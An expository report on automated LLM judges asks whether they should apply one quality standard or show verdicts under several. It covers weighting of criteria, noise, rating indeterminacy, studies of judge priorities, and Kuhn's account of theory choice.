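# Should an Automated Judge Apply One Standard of Quality or Show Several?

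## Automated judges and the standards they apply

An automated judge is an artificial intelligence (AI) system, usually a large language model (LLM), that scores, ranks or reviews work made by people or machines. Most researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge", a term that first covered language models that graded other language models' output. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use it more broadly, for any model that applies a rubric or policy to human or machine work. The proposed uses they list include scientific peer review, grading student assignments, content moderation and hiring.

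In all of these tasks, experts can disagree about what good work is. An automated judge still produces a verdict, which depends on its criteria and how it weights them. Sometimes a designer has specified these in writing, but often they result from the model's training without anyone having chosen them.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge's inputs and outputs, following an earlier survey by Li and colleagues. The judge receives the work, some criteria and, in some designs, a reference answer. It may assess items singly, in pairs or as a list. It returns a score, label, ranking or written assessment, sometimes with an explanation and suggestions for improvement. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), which tests language models on magistrate-level legal tasks, the judge receives the exam question, the official marking rubric with its allocation of points,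 and a model's answer. It returns a score from 0 to 10 and a short justification.

### What judges are for

*Magis-Bench* uses automated judges for their oldest purpose, comparing models. Two good answers to a legal problem can differ in almost every word, so a program that matched text against a reference answer would mark one of them wrong. Human experts could grade the answers, but that would be slow and expensive.

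A judge can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by shifting it towards the answers that earn more reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), each question comes with a list of rubric items whose weights sum to one. A judge model marks each item as satisfied or not, and the reward is the total weight of the satisfied items. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an answer that misses only the middle item earns 0.7. A badly chosen weight does more harm here than in a benchmark, where it misranks some models, because training shifts the model itself towards whatever the weight favours.

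Automated judges also review human work. Singapore's Education Ministry has a tool called Markly that helps teachers give feedback on school essays, as Tushara reported in *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (2026). The AAAI-26 conference supplied one AI review, without a score or recommendation, for each of 22,977 papers, according to Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026), several versions of ChatGPT scored journal articles from their titles and abstracts on the four-star scale of the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the United Kingdom's periodic assessment of university research. One of the prompts called for separate scores for originality, significance and rigour as well as an overall score.

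### How researchers check a judge

Evaluators usually check an automated judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. Several people rate each item in a set, and the evaluators combine the ratings of each item into a single "correct" rating, a pooled label, which many researchers call a gold label. The judge then rates the same items, and its score is the share of its ratings that match the pooled labels.

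Suppose five reviewers compare two papers and split three to two. Under a majority rule, the pooled label records the choice of the three, and a judge that makes the same choice gets full credit. The label omits the other two ratings and all five reviewers' reasons.

Researchers report how closely a judge matches human raters as a percentage, as Cohen's kappa (which corrects for agreement expected by chance), or as a correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites the best-known early result, Zheng and colleagues' finding that strong judges agreed with human preferences on general chat tasks more than 80% of the time. When ratings of individual items are unavailable, researchers use a proxy. The study of novelty claims, for example, compared ChatGPT's scores for articles with a proxy based on departments' REF results.

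Chehbouni and colleagues treat this check as a test of convergent validity, a social-science term for trusting a new measure because it correlates with an accepted measure of the same thing. The inference is only as reliable as the human ratings behind it, and a pooled label can mislead when the raters had good reasons to differ. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) points out that aggregate agreement can also hide differences between judges and people over which items are hard to rate.

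### Criteria, weights, thresholds, rubrics and standards

A criterion is one respect in which work can be better or worse, such as rigour or originality. Naming a criterion does not settle what an evaluator should look for, so it also has to be interpreted. Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda (2025), in *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?*, give the example of rigour in the REF's instructions to assessors. One assessor could take it to mean reproducibility and removing as much subjectivity as possible, while another could take it to include reflexivity, coherent interpretation and richness of context where the research calls for them.

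Papers also define plainer terms, such as fluency, inconsistently. Chehbouni and colleagues compared papers that tested automated judges on SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries. The benchmark's creators had asked human raters to assess fluency, defined as whether individual sentences were grammatical and well written. One later paper gave its judge a definition that covered spelling, punctuation and word choice across the whole summary, and another gave its judge no definition.

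A criterion's weight is its share of the total score. Sadler's *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009) calls the usual university grading scheme "rate-weight-sum". The assessor rates a piece of work on each criterion, multiplies each rating by a fixed weight and adds the results. REF 2029's *Guidance on Submissions* (2025) applies weights to whole university departments, assigning 55% of a department's result to its contribution to knowledge, 25% to engagement and impact, and 20% to strategy, people and research environment.

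A threshold is a level that work must reach, on one criterion or overall, to earn a verdict such as "accept" or "safe". A weighted sum lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another, and a threshold on a single criterion can prevent that. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, uses both. Its reward is a weighted average, but an agent that violates any strict criterion receives a penalty score for the whole dimension to which that criterion belongs. The data do not determine where a threshold should lie. Guerdan and colleagues call the cutoff "a policy determination" and mention a dataset of online comments whose creators set it at one half for classing a comment as toxic.

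A rubric is a written list of criteria, sometimes weighted, for a judge to apply. Many rubrics are tables that describe several levels of performance on each criterion.

A standard consists of a set of criteria, an interpretation of each, their relative weights and the level that counts as good enough. A verdict is the overall judgement reached by applying a standard to a piece of work. Sadler uses "standard" more narrowly, to mean only a level of quality. This report uses the wider sense because evaluators who share a list of criteria and a pass mark can still reach opposite verdicts if they interpret or weight the criteria differently.

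A rubric rarely defines a standard completely. *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (2025) includes a prompt that tells ChatGPT to assess articles on the REF scale. Four stars mean work that is "world-leading in terms of originality, significance and rigour", and the definitions of the lower levels also combine these three criteria. None of the definitions settles the score of an article that is superb in rigour and modest in originality, but ChatGPT will score it anyway. According to research by Feuer and colleagues, cited by Chehbouni and colleagues, judge models give some criteria more weight than others without being told to. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found that panels grading Thai bar-exam essays agreed where the rubric settled the matter and diverged where it gave no guidance.

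### Two papers and two sets of weights

Paper A scores 9 out of 10 for rigour, 4 for originality and 5 for significance. Paper B scores 5, 8 and 6 on the same criteria. Two experienced evaluators accept all six scores. One cares most about whether results will hold up, so she gives rigour a weight of 0.6 and the other two criteria 0.2 each. The other is looking for new ideas, so he gives rigour 0.2, originality 0.5 and significance 0.3.

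| Weights for rigour, originality, significance | Paper A (9, 4, 5) | Paper B (5, 8, 6) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 7.2 | 5.8 | A |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 5.3 | 6.8 | B |
| 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 (average of the two) | 6.25 | 6.30 | B, barely |

Paper A's total in the top row is 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.2, and the other totals follow in the same way. The two evaluators agree on all the facts about both papers and made no arithmetic errors.

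A designer who wanted a single answer might average the two sets of weights, as in the bottom row, but neither evaluator holds the averaged weights. They produce a near tie, whereas the evaluator who favours rigour puts A ahead by 1.4 points and the one who favours originality puts B ahead by 1.5.

Which paper wins depends on the weights. If rigour has weight r and originality has weight o, significance has the remaining 1 − r − o, and paper A leads paper B by 5r − 3o − 1. This lead is 1.4 for the evaluator who favours rigour, −1.5 for the one who favours originality and −0.05 for the average of the two, which is so close to zero that a small change in the weights could change the winner.

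Thresholds can override the weights. A journal that requires at least 6 for rigour rejects paper B, and one that requires at least 5 for originality rejects paper A. The six scores are also open to dispute, since an evaluator who defines rigour differently might not give paper A a 9.

A single total also doesn't show how a piece of work earned it. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) points out that when a training reward adds up points for satisfied criteria, answers with different strengths and weaknesses can receive the same number. The paper proposes treating the pattern of satisfied criteria as evidence about one underlying quality instead. This method is meant for rubrics whose criteria all indicate a shared target, a condition that would be hard to defend for two evaluators who want different things from a paper.

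### How many standards, and whether the judge states them

The number of standards an automated judge applies is separate from whether it discloses them. Existing systems come close to all four combinations of one or several standards, disclosed or undisclosed.

*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, applies one standard and states it. Its rubric follows the steps that German lawyers learn for writing an opinion: pose the question, define the legal terms, apply them to the facts, and state the result. The documentation gives the weight of every dimension, and those that correspond to these steps carry 90 of the 100 points. A fixed conversion turns the total into a grade on the German scale from 0 to 18. Part of the standard remains hidden because the marking model still has to interpret each dimension, but a lawyer who thinks the rubric undervalues something can see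 which part of it to object to.

A judge can also apply one standard that nobody can read. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) concerns judges tuned to reproduce the ratings people gave. A soft prompt is a string of numbers, adjusted in training, that steers a model much as written instructions would. The tuned judge follows whatever policy the annotators' ratings imply, which no document sets out. A similar question arises in comparative judgement, an assessment method in which a judge picks the better of two pieces of writing. After a year of AI judging in such assessments, Christodoulou and Wheadon considered what the AI is doing when it judges (*The black box of AI assessment*, 2026).

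A panel of models is the nearest case to a judge that applies several standards without stating them. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark built on German public-law exams, has three models from different developers grade every essay, which limits the influence of any one model's preferences. All three follow the same instructions. If they still weigh structure, completeness and depth of reasoning differently, they are grading each essay by several standards that no one has described. But they may differ only in severity or by chance, so using three models does not guarantee three standards. *Magis-Bench* uses four judges and reports each one's scores beside the mean. Readers can therefore see that the judges differ, but not which priorities, if any, explain the difference.

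Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT score articles by several openly stated standards. The 1,490 articles came from eight pairs of competing schools of thought in sociology, such as positivism and postmodernism. ChatGPT scored each article under a neutral prompt and under prompts that made it a follower of one school or the other, with or without open opposition to the rival. For 14 of the 16 schools, articles received their lowest average score when ChatGPT was told to follow the rival school and oppose the article's own. Readers of the study know which standpoint produced which score, but someone who saw only ChatGPT's written reports would not, because the researchers found no report that justified a low score by the article's failure to fit a school. The researchers were testing for bias, not trying to build a judge with several standards, and they advise keeping prompts neutral between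 schools unless there is a clear reason to do otherwise.

### The question

Researchers who see automated judges disagree can differ on whether a judge should give one verdict or show which standards lead to which verdicts. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a panel of judge models was given the written principles that the AI company Anthropic uses to guide its models' behaviour, and the judges often reached different conclusions about the same scenario. The researchers treated this mainly as inconsistency, and proposed tighter rules and limits on how models may interpret them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who discuss the experiment, see in it a range of reasonable moral positions that a single verdict would hide, although they accept that models must often settle on one interpretation to be useful.

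A single-standard judge gives one verdict, normally the one that best matches a pooled human rating. Its defenders hold that a judge should reduce disagreement to an answer most raters would accept and people can act on. A multi-standard judge gives a verdict under each of several defensible standards, meaning standards that each survive informed criticism. Its defenders hold that when informed people differ for good reasons, whoever uses the verdict should be able to see the choice between their standards. Given papers A and B, a single-standard judge would name a winner or declare a tie. A multi-standard judge would report that A wins by 7.2 to 5.8 for an evaluator who gives rigour a weight of 0.6, and that B wins by 6.8 to 5.3 for one who gives originality a weight of 0.5.

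## Why judges disagree: mistakes, unclear instructions and different priorities

The two evaluators who ranked papers A and B differently had agreed on every score, so only the weights they gave those scores could explain the split. A designer usually sees only two conflicting verdicts, and the cause could be anything from a tired rater to a real disagreement about what good work is.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

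In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use "noise" to mean variation among judgements that ought to be the same. They divide it into three kinds, which they illustrate with two judges in one courthouse who each sentence the same ten offenders. Level noise is the difference between the judges' average sentences. Occasion noise is the variation in the sentence one judge would give the same offender on different days, depending on tiredness or mood. Pattern noise is a difference in how the judges rank the cases. For example, a generally tough judge may go easier on certain offences, and a generally lenient one may be severe when the victim was vulnerable. They say that pattern noise is often the largest of the three.

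*Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the book to cancer radiotherapy, gives the mean squared error of a set of judgements as bias² + noise², where bias is the average error and noise is the spread of the errors. For noise across a whole system, system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise², where pattern noise includes occasion noise.

The formula counts a difference in weights as noise, as the totals for papers A and B show. The evaluator who favours rigour gave the papers 7.2 and 5.8, an average of 6.5. The one who favours originality gave them 5.3 and 6.8, an average of 6.05. Their averages are close, so there is little level noise. But they ranked the papers in opposite orders, and pattern noise makes up 91% of the squared system noise. A noise audit, which measures how much people differ when they judge the same cases, would therefore indicate a serious problem here, although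 neither evaluator made a mistake.

Occasion noise, the variation in a person's judgments caused by irrelevant circumstances such as mood, is the easiest kind of noise to distinguish from a difference in standards. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that criminal sentences can vary with the outside temperature, and nobody would defend a standard that depends on the temperature. A person can also change standards for a reason between one reading and the next, but that isn't occasion noise.

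Level noise is harder to classify. Two examiners who rank every essay identically may still disagree about how good an essay has to be to pass. One of them may be harsh out of habit, or each may have a pass mark they could defend.

Pattern noise would include the effects of judges' different weights, mixed with chance. Sibony and Sunstein accept that it "reflects the values, preferences, and tastes of individuals". They still count it as noise because a defendant's sentence should not depend on which judge they get. This is an argument for having one standard, but they aren't claiming that either judge has misread the case. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* cites a related point by Gilhooly and Sleeman that two judges who each follow a fixed rule will produce noise if their rules differ, even without any randomness.

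Whether noise is error also depends on what people are judging. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* distinguishes predictive judgements, which aim at a true value, from evaluative ones, which have no true value. Ten analysts' forecasts of next year's sales can later be checked against the actual sales, but no later event can settle how much originality should have counted in judging a paper. Sibony also said in the McKinsey interview that only about a quarter of an employee's performance rating relates to actual performance and the rest is noise. This is only correct if managers agree on what performance means. If one manager values reliability and another values initiative, some of the remaining three quarters comes from their different views of what the job requires.

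Language models often give different outputs for the same input, so Sibony and Sunstein's description of algorithms as free of noise doesn't always hold for automated judges. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that judge models had low reliability when they scored the same text repeatedly, with ratings "almost arbitrary in the worst case". *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a much milder case, in which the variance between two runs of one judge was about 13 times smaller than the variance between different judges. The amount of occasion noise evidently depends on the model and the task. A designer can measure it just by running the judge twice, and should do so before interpreting a difference between two judges.

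Statistical models can separate some of the other components. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) models a judge's probability of preferring one of two candidates as the sum of several terms: the panel's underlying preference on that item (multiplied by a factor specific to the judge), the judge's general lean, the effects of changed test conditions, and a residual. Because the model gives the panel only one underlying preference per item, if one judge consistently gives originality more weight than the rest, most of that difference ends up in the residual, together with chance. This kind of model is therefore good at finding judges that depart from the consensus, but it can't show whether they depart for a reason.

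### Six sources of disagreement

Sorting disagreements by cause is more useful to a designer, because each cause calls for a different response. The table illustrates six causes using two referees of the same papers.

| Source | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | One referee skips the appendix that contains the robustness checks | A second, careful reading |
| Factual error | One referee wrongly believes that an earlier paper already had the result | Evidence |
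| Ambiguous instructions | One takes "originality" to mean a new method, the other a new finding | A clearer definition |
| Different perception of the work | Both mean the same by "clear", but only one finds the argument clear | Comparing notes, sometimes nothing |
| Different weights | One gives rigour 0.6, the other 0.2 | A change in someone's priorities |
| Different thresholds | One requires at least 6 for rigour, the other accepts 5 | Agreement on a cutoff |

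Carelessness and factual error are mistakes by the referee's own lights. A referee who learns of the skipped appendix will want to read it.

When instructions are ambiguous, two referees may both follow them faithfully but interpret a criterion differently. Because the interpretation of a criterion is part of a standard, they are then applying different standards without intending to. A clearer definition will bring their verdicts closer together, but whoever writes it will also be choosing between the two standards, and may not notice.

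A difference in perception may or may not be a mistake. If one referee thinks an argument is valid and the other sees a gap in it, at least one of them is wrong, but if they disagree about whether the prose is vivid or overwritten, there may be nothing to correct. Referees can still use different weights and thresholds after they have settled everything else, so these are the clearest candidates for a real difference of standards. A standard that persists isn't necessarily a good one, though, since a referee could also persist in giving extra weight to papers by friends.

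The pattern of disagreements can narrow down the cause. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) argues that if careless human labels explained a judge's apparent errors, the judge would score some items above the human label and others below it, and the errors would cluster on items the human raters had disagreed about. On ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English, 99.5% of one judge's errors were scores below the human rating, so the judge was applying a stricter standard. The paper suggests that trained raters may grade against what they expect of a particular population, and that describing the top level as "native-like facility" may have made the judge stricter. If so, the disagreement comes partly from a different threshold and partly from an ambiguous instruction.

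In another test from the same paper, on the factuality of long answers, the judge matched the human rating on 46.3% of the items where raters disagreed and on 17.4% of the items where they were unanimous. Only 23 items were unanimous, but if noisy labels had caused the mismatches, the judge would have matched the human rating more often on those items than on the disputed ones.

### Items that deserve more than one rating

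The table treats each referee as having a single answer, but a careful rater could often honestly give more than one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. The notes to the paper's code list three causes: missing cultural or linguistic context, an imprecise definition of the property being rated, and fundamental disagreement among raters.

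Most rating tasks hide this condition because they use forced choice, where the rater must pick exactly one option. The alternative is to ask for a response set, which contains every option the rater finds reasonable. A yes/no question has three possible response sets: only Yes, only No, or both.

In the first version of the paper, Guerdan and colleagues model how raters' considered views become the forced choices that evaluators see.

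1. Each rater has a stable response set, the options that he or she would consistently endorse when working carefully. For a given item, the vector θ* lists the share of raters who hold each stable set.
2. Raters make mistakes. The error matrix E gives the probability that someone with a certain stable set reports each of the possible sets, so Eθ* is the distribution of reported sets.
3. Raters who find several options reasonable still have to pick one. The forced-choice matrix F gives the probability of each pick for each reported set.
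4. The distribution of forced choices, O, is then F(Eθ*). This is the decomposition theorem. It assumes that, on a given item, E and F are the same for every rater.

Suppose 100 people are asked whether a chatbot's reply is helpful. After careful thought, 30 would accept only Yes, 20 would accept only No, and 50 would find both answers reasonable, perhaps because the reply is accurate but long. But 5 of those 50 overlook the case for No and report only Yes by mistake, and another 5 overlook the case for Yes and report only No.

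| | Only Yes | Only No | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable response sets | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Reported response sets | 35 | 25 | 40 |

The evaluators then require everyone to pick one answer. Suppose people who are torn call a reply "helpful" only if it clearly meets the standard, so only 20% of them pick Yes. Of the 40 who reported both, 8 pick Yes and 32 pick No. That brings the totals to 43 for Yes and 57 for No, so the pooled label is "not helpful".

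If 80% of the torn raters had picked Yes instead, the vote would have been 67 to 33 for Yes, even though the raters' opinions of the reply were the same and only their choice when both answers fit had changed. The errors had a much smaller effect. Without them, the original vote would have been 40 to 60 instead of 43 to 57.

Forced choices can't show that any of this has happened. A different group, in which 43 people accept only Yes, 57 accept only No and nobody accepts both, would produce the same vote. A second theorem in the first version shows more generally that, even if raters never make errors, forced choices reveal the distribution of response sets only when the task is fully specified, meaning that it offers a separate option for each possible set. The yes/no question would become fully specified with a third option, Maybe, and an instruction to choose it whenever both answers are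 reasonable.

The example also shows how an evaluator can choose the wrong judge. Instead of taking a majority vote, the evaluator can count a reply as helpful when the share of raters who include Yes in their response set reaches a cutoff. Here, 80 of the 100 raters consider Yes reasonable on reflection, so the reply is helpful at a cutoff of one half. Scoring judges against the pooled label would then reward a judge that wrongly calls the reply unhelpful and penalize one that correctly calls it helpful. The problem is worst when human raters and judge models lean in opposite directions on items where both answers fit, and the evaluator can't detect this from people's forced choices alone.

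In simulations for the first version, the way judges tended to settle open cases affected the choice of judge more than rater error did, even when raters reported the wrong set 30% of the time. Rater error often doesn't change the ranking of the candidate judges because it affects the standard they are all measured against, whereas a judge's way of settling open cases affects only that judge's score.

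The first version then tested five language models as judges of toxic comments. The human raters had been forced to choose one answer, and the data combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". Guerdan and colleagues therefore tried different assumptions about what share of people in this merged category would also have accepted "toxic" as a reasonable answer. When they assumed 20% or less, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first on the usual check against majority labels and was also the best of the five at deciding which comments to filter out. At 30%, it still ranked first on the usual check, but its filtering decisions matched those of the human raters on 55% of comments, compared with 84% for Mistral Small. The gap is about a third of Mistral Small's rate, in line with the 34% shortfall that the first version's abstract reports.

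That number is based on one dataset and on response sets that the researchers had to infer. The final version covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In the worst case, the usual check selects a judge that performs 31% worse than the one selected with response sets. In an example from the code's notes, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranks fourth under forced choice.

Collecting response sets need not be expensive. According to the notes, if raters give both a forced choice and a response set for about 100 items, that is enough to estimate the response sets behind an existing set of forced choices reasonably well. For a simple yes/no task, raters may find a response set easier because they don't have to settle on a single answer. Raters who are torn between answers are just as torn under forced choice, which hides this by recording only one tick. The notes give this as a reply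 to the worry that raters will tick everything and make the data useless.

A response set records which verdicts someone accepts, but not their reasons. If asked which paper is better, the evaluator who favours rigour would answer "only A" and the one who favours originality would answer "only B". Neither is undecided, so forced choice would lose nothing, but their answers would show only that they disagree, not how they weigh the criteria. An editor who respected both standards would answer "both", and the set would not show why. To find the reasons, researchers have to ask about the criteria separately from the verdict.

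### Agreement on qualities, disagreement on winners

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 language models pick the better response in each of 50,013 pairs from 17 public datasets. Separately, they asked each model which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as specificity, warmth, rigour and factual accuracy. They use "perception" for the attribute comparisons and "prioritization" for how much each attribute matters to the overall choice.

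Models often favour whichever response comes first or second, so the researchers asked every attribute question in both orders and kept only the answers that stayed the same. They left two small models out of the main comparison because both picked the second position about 80% of the time. Among the remaining 19, pairs of judges that chose the same winner agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons they could both make, while pairs that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9%.

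Of 19 judges comparing two responses with advice on working out at home, eight preferred response A and eleven preferred response B. All 19 found B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer on insightfulness found A more insightful. The judges identified the same trade-off between specificity and insight but resolved it differently, much as the two evaluators did with papers A and B.

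Agreement averaged 85.9% but varied widely between attributes. Across all 21 judges, those that chose different winners agreed 92.5% of the time on which response was wordier and 91.5% on which was more harmful. They agreed only 66.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 64.2% on factual accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. In general, judges agreed less on the attributes that best predicted their verdicts. So when two judges disagree about a factual answer, there is a good chance that the cause is a mistake by one of them rather than different priorities.

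The agreement also depends on which comparisons count. When two judges chose different winners, both gave a stable answer, meaning the same answer in both orders, on only about 22% of the attribute questions. When the researchers used a single reading instead of requiring stable answers, judges agreed about as often on attributes (76.5%) as on overall verdicts (76.7%). The filter may exaggerate agreement on attributes relative to overall verdicts, which weren't filtered this way. The 85.9% figure supports only the narrower claim that judges mostly agree about the qualities they can each detect reliably.

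Cao and colleagues then looked for disagreements that differences in perception could not explain. They selected cases in which two judges both gave stable answers on at least 20 attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed on at least one attribute.

Not all of the 14.5% reflects different priorities. Leaving out the two small models lowers it to about 12.0%, and requiring agreement on at least 40 attributes instead of 20 lowers it to 7.5%, though this also changes which responses are in the sample. Cao and colleagues list other possible contributors: attributes on which a judge gave no stable answer, qualities missing from the list, noise, and the size of the differences between responses. Size could matter a good deal, because the analysis records only which response has more of an attribute.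 Two judges could agree that response B is more original, disagree about whether it is slightly or vastly more original, and choose different winners even with the same weights.

The weights that judges give to different attributes are more direct evidence that their priorities differ. For each judge, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a formula that predicts the judge's choices from a weighted sum of its attribute comparisons. Weights fitted to two halves of the data were very similar for the same judge, with a reliability between 0.911 and 0.986, but the average correlation between different judges was only 0.609. A simulation in which all the judges shared one set of weights produced an average correlation of 0.944, so estimation error accounts for little of the difference. The weights still differed when the researchers replaced each judge's attribute comparisons with the majority's.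 With these shared comparisons, Google's Gemma-4-31B gives more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and the older Gemma-3-27B gives more weight to empathy than to correctness.

These weights describe a judge's behaviour, not how the model reaches a verdict internally. A linear formula also can't represent a judge that gives weight to empathy in a question about grief but ignores it in one about tax. Perception still matters too. The fitted formulas predicted 82.2% of the judges' choices, which fell to 79.9% when the researchers swapped in another judge's weights and to 73.9% when they swapped in another judge's perceptions. The two swaps aren't the same size, so they don't settle whether weights or perceptions matter more, but they do show that disagreement among judges isn't purely a matter of priorities.

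A small human study found a similar pattern. Seven people rated 23 pairs, including 21 on which the models had disagreed. On those 21, they agreed about the winner 57.6% of the time and about the attributes 92.8% of the time. The researchers had picked pairs whose differences were easy to inspect, and asked about only two or three attributes for each. The study shows that people can agree about the attributes and still disagree about the winner, but not how often this happens.

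### Changing only the weights

If a judge's priorities are separate from its perceptions, a designer should be able to change its verdicts by changing only its priorities. Cao and colleagues tested this by keeping every attribute comparison fixed and fitting new weights to part of each dataset's reference labels. These labels record which response people, another AI model or a benchmark's creators preferred. On the held-out data, agreement with the labels rose for all 21 judges, from an average of 66.48% to 71.97%.

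RM-Bench inflates the average gain. In every pair the researchers took from it, the response labelled as better is plain and the other is more elaborate. Weights that penalise length and formatting therefore pick the right response in nearly all of these pairs, and agreement on them rose from 65.05% to 94.44%. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 3.99 percentage points.

The method lowered average agreement by 2.35 points on JudgeBench, where many labels depend on which answer is correct. Agreement for the largest judge, Kimi-K3, fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. A judge that can work out the right answer does worse when a weighted list of attributes replaces its verdict.

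Agreeing more often with one dataset's labels doesn't make a judge better in general, because the labels in different datasets favor different qualities. Choosing the longer response matches 79% of the labels in Nectar, a dataset of AI-generated preferences, but only 27% of those in PPE Best-of-K, a benchmark that includes comparisons based on correctness. These figures partly reflect how the datasets' creators built the pairs, but weights fitted to one dataset would still give misleading results on the other. A designer who uses those weights adopts that dataset's standard.

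Most designers would try a written rubric before fitting weights. The researchers compared the two approaches for four judges, using the same six attributes either as criteria in a prompt or as the only inputs to the fitted formula.

| Judge | No change | Rubric in the prompt | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79% | 66.83% | 68.58% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74% | 68.14% | 70.94% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79% | 73.33% | 73.26% |
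| Llama-4-Scout | 66.91% | 68.07% | 70.69% |

The rubric helped every judge, but not always by bringing its priorities closer to the intended ones. With the rubric, Qwen3.5-4B agreed with the labels more often, but the weights that best described its choices moved further from the target. The rubric listed the criteria without weights, so the experiment doesn't show how well a judge would follow weights stated in the prompt. That matters for any design that lets users adjust the weights.

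The other alternative was fine-tuning, which trains the model itself on the labels. With 256 labels per dataset, new weights did better than fine-tuning for all four judges. With all the training labels, fine-tuning did better for three of the four, probably because one fixed set of weights per dataset can't capture priorities that change from question to question.

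## Kuhn's criteria for good theories and the problem of combining them

Scientists choosing between theories also have to weigh several criteria. Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that no proof can settle such a choice. Some critics took this to mean that scientists choose by "mob psychology". Kuhn replied in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) that scientists share good reasons for their choices, but these reasons leave room for disagreement.

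### Kuhn's argument

The argument has five steps.

1. Scientists share criteria for a good theory. Kuhn lists five and doesn't claim that the list is complete. A theory should be accurate, so that its consequences agree with observations. It should be consistent, both internally and with other accepted theories. It should have broad scope and explain more than the facts it was first meant to explain. It should be simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected. And it should be fruitful, leading to new findings.
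2. Each criterion is imprecise, so scientists can legitimately differ about how it applies to a particular theory.
3. The criteria conflict. One theory may be simpler while its rival fits better with accepted physics.
4. Nothing that scientists share settles how to interpret each criterion or how much weight to give it.
5. Two scientists can therefore accept the same criteria and the same evidence, choose different theories, and both be rational.

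Kuhn's main example is the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun and planets circle a stationary earth, and Copernicus's, in which the earth and the other planets circle the sun. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death, so accuracy didn't decide between them. Consistency favoured Ptolemy's, because the physics of the time, which explained how stones fall and how water pumps work, required a stationary earth at the centre.

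Simplicity favoured Copernicus, but only on one interpretation. Calculating a planet's position on a given night took about as much work in either system. But to explain the broad pattern of the planets' motions, such as why they sometimes appear to move backwards, Copernicus needed one circle per planet where Ptolemy needed two.

Kuhn considers accuracy the most decisive of the five criteria, but competing theories can each be more accurate about different facts. The oxygen theory of combustion explained the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which the older phlogiston theory had hardly addressed, while the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do, which the oxygen theory could not. Chemists had to decide which of these facts was more important to explain.

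The philosopher Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, argues that the imprecision of the criteria is part of the weighting problem. Simplicity, for example, can be split into economy of mathematical apparatus and ease of calculation. Each of these is clear enough, so the remaining problem is to decide how much each should count. But splitting makes the list of criteria longer, and there is no obvious place to stop.

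Kuhn thought that science benefits when scientists weigh the criteria differently. Kepler made heliocentric astronomy more accurate only because he had already chosen it for other reasons. If every astronomer had waited for it to become more accurate before adopting it, nobody would have made those improvements, and Copernicus's work might have been forgotten. A single shared rule would move all scientists to a new theory at once or keep them all with the old one. When their weights differ, some develop the new theory while others keep working on the old one, which spreads the risk. This gives a scientific community a reason to tolerate different weights, but it doesn't show that any particular set of weights is right.

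### Norton's objection to calling the criteria "values"

Kuhn calls his criteria values because they guide a choice without dictating it. The philosopher John Norton objects to the word in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*. He argues that people usually want what they value for its own sake, whereas scientists should want simplicity only if it helps them find true theories. People can also choose their values, so two people with opposite values can agree to disagree. But whether a criterion leads to the truth depends on what the world is like, so deciding to value astrology can't make it a reliable guide.

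Norton had put this more bluntly in a note to seminar students, *HPS 2501/Phil 2600 Philosophy of Science Fall 2011* (2011). Norton argues that everything Kuhn says about scientists' values also applies to a cult whose members share a stable but vague set of values and argue at length about how to apply them. Kuhn doesn't explain why the scientists' criteria work better. Two of them are easy to explain, since an inconsistent theory can't be true and true predictions count in a theory's favour. Simplicity is the hardest to explain, because the world is not simple.

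Norton thinks that a criterion such as simplicity stands in for the background facts that actually support a theory. The Copernican case shows how an apparent preference for simplicity can involve evidence. Seen from the earth, the planets share certain wobbles in their motion. Ptolemy's followers had to treat this as a coincidence, but it follows from Copernicus's theory, because observers on a moving earth would see every planet wobble in step.

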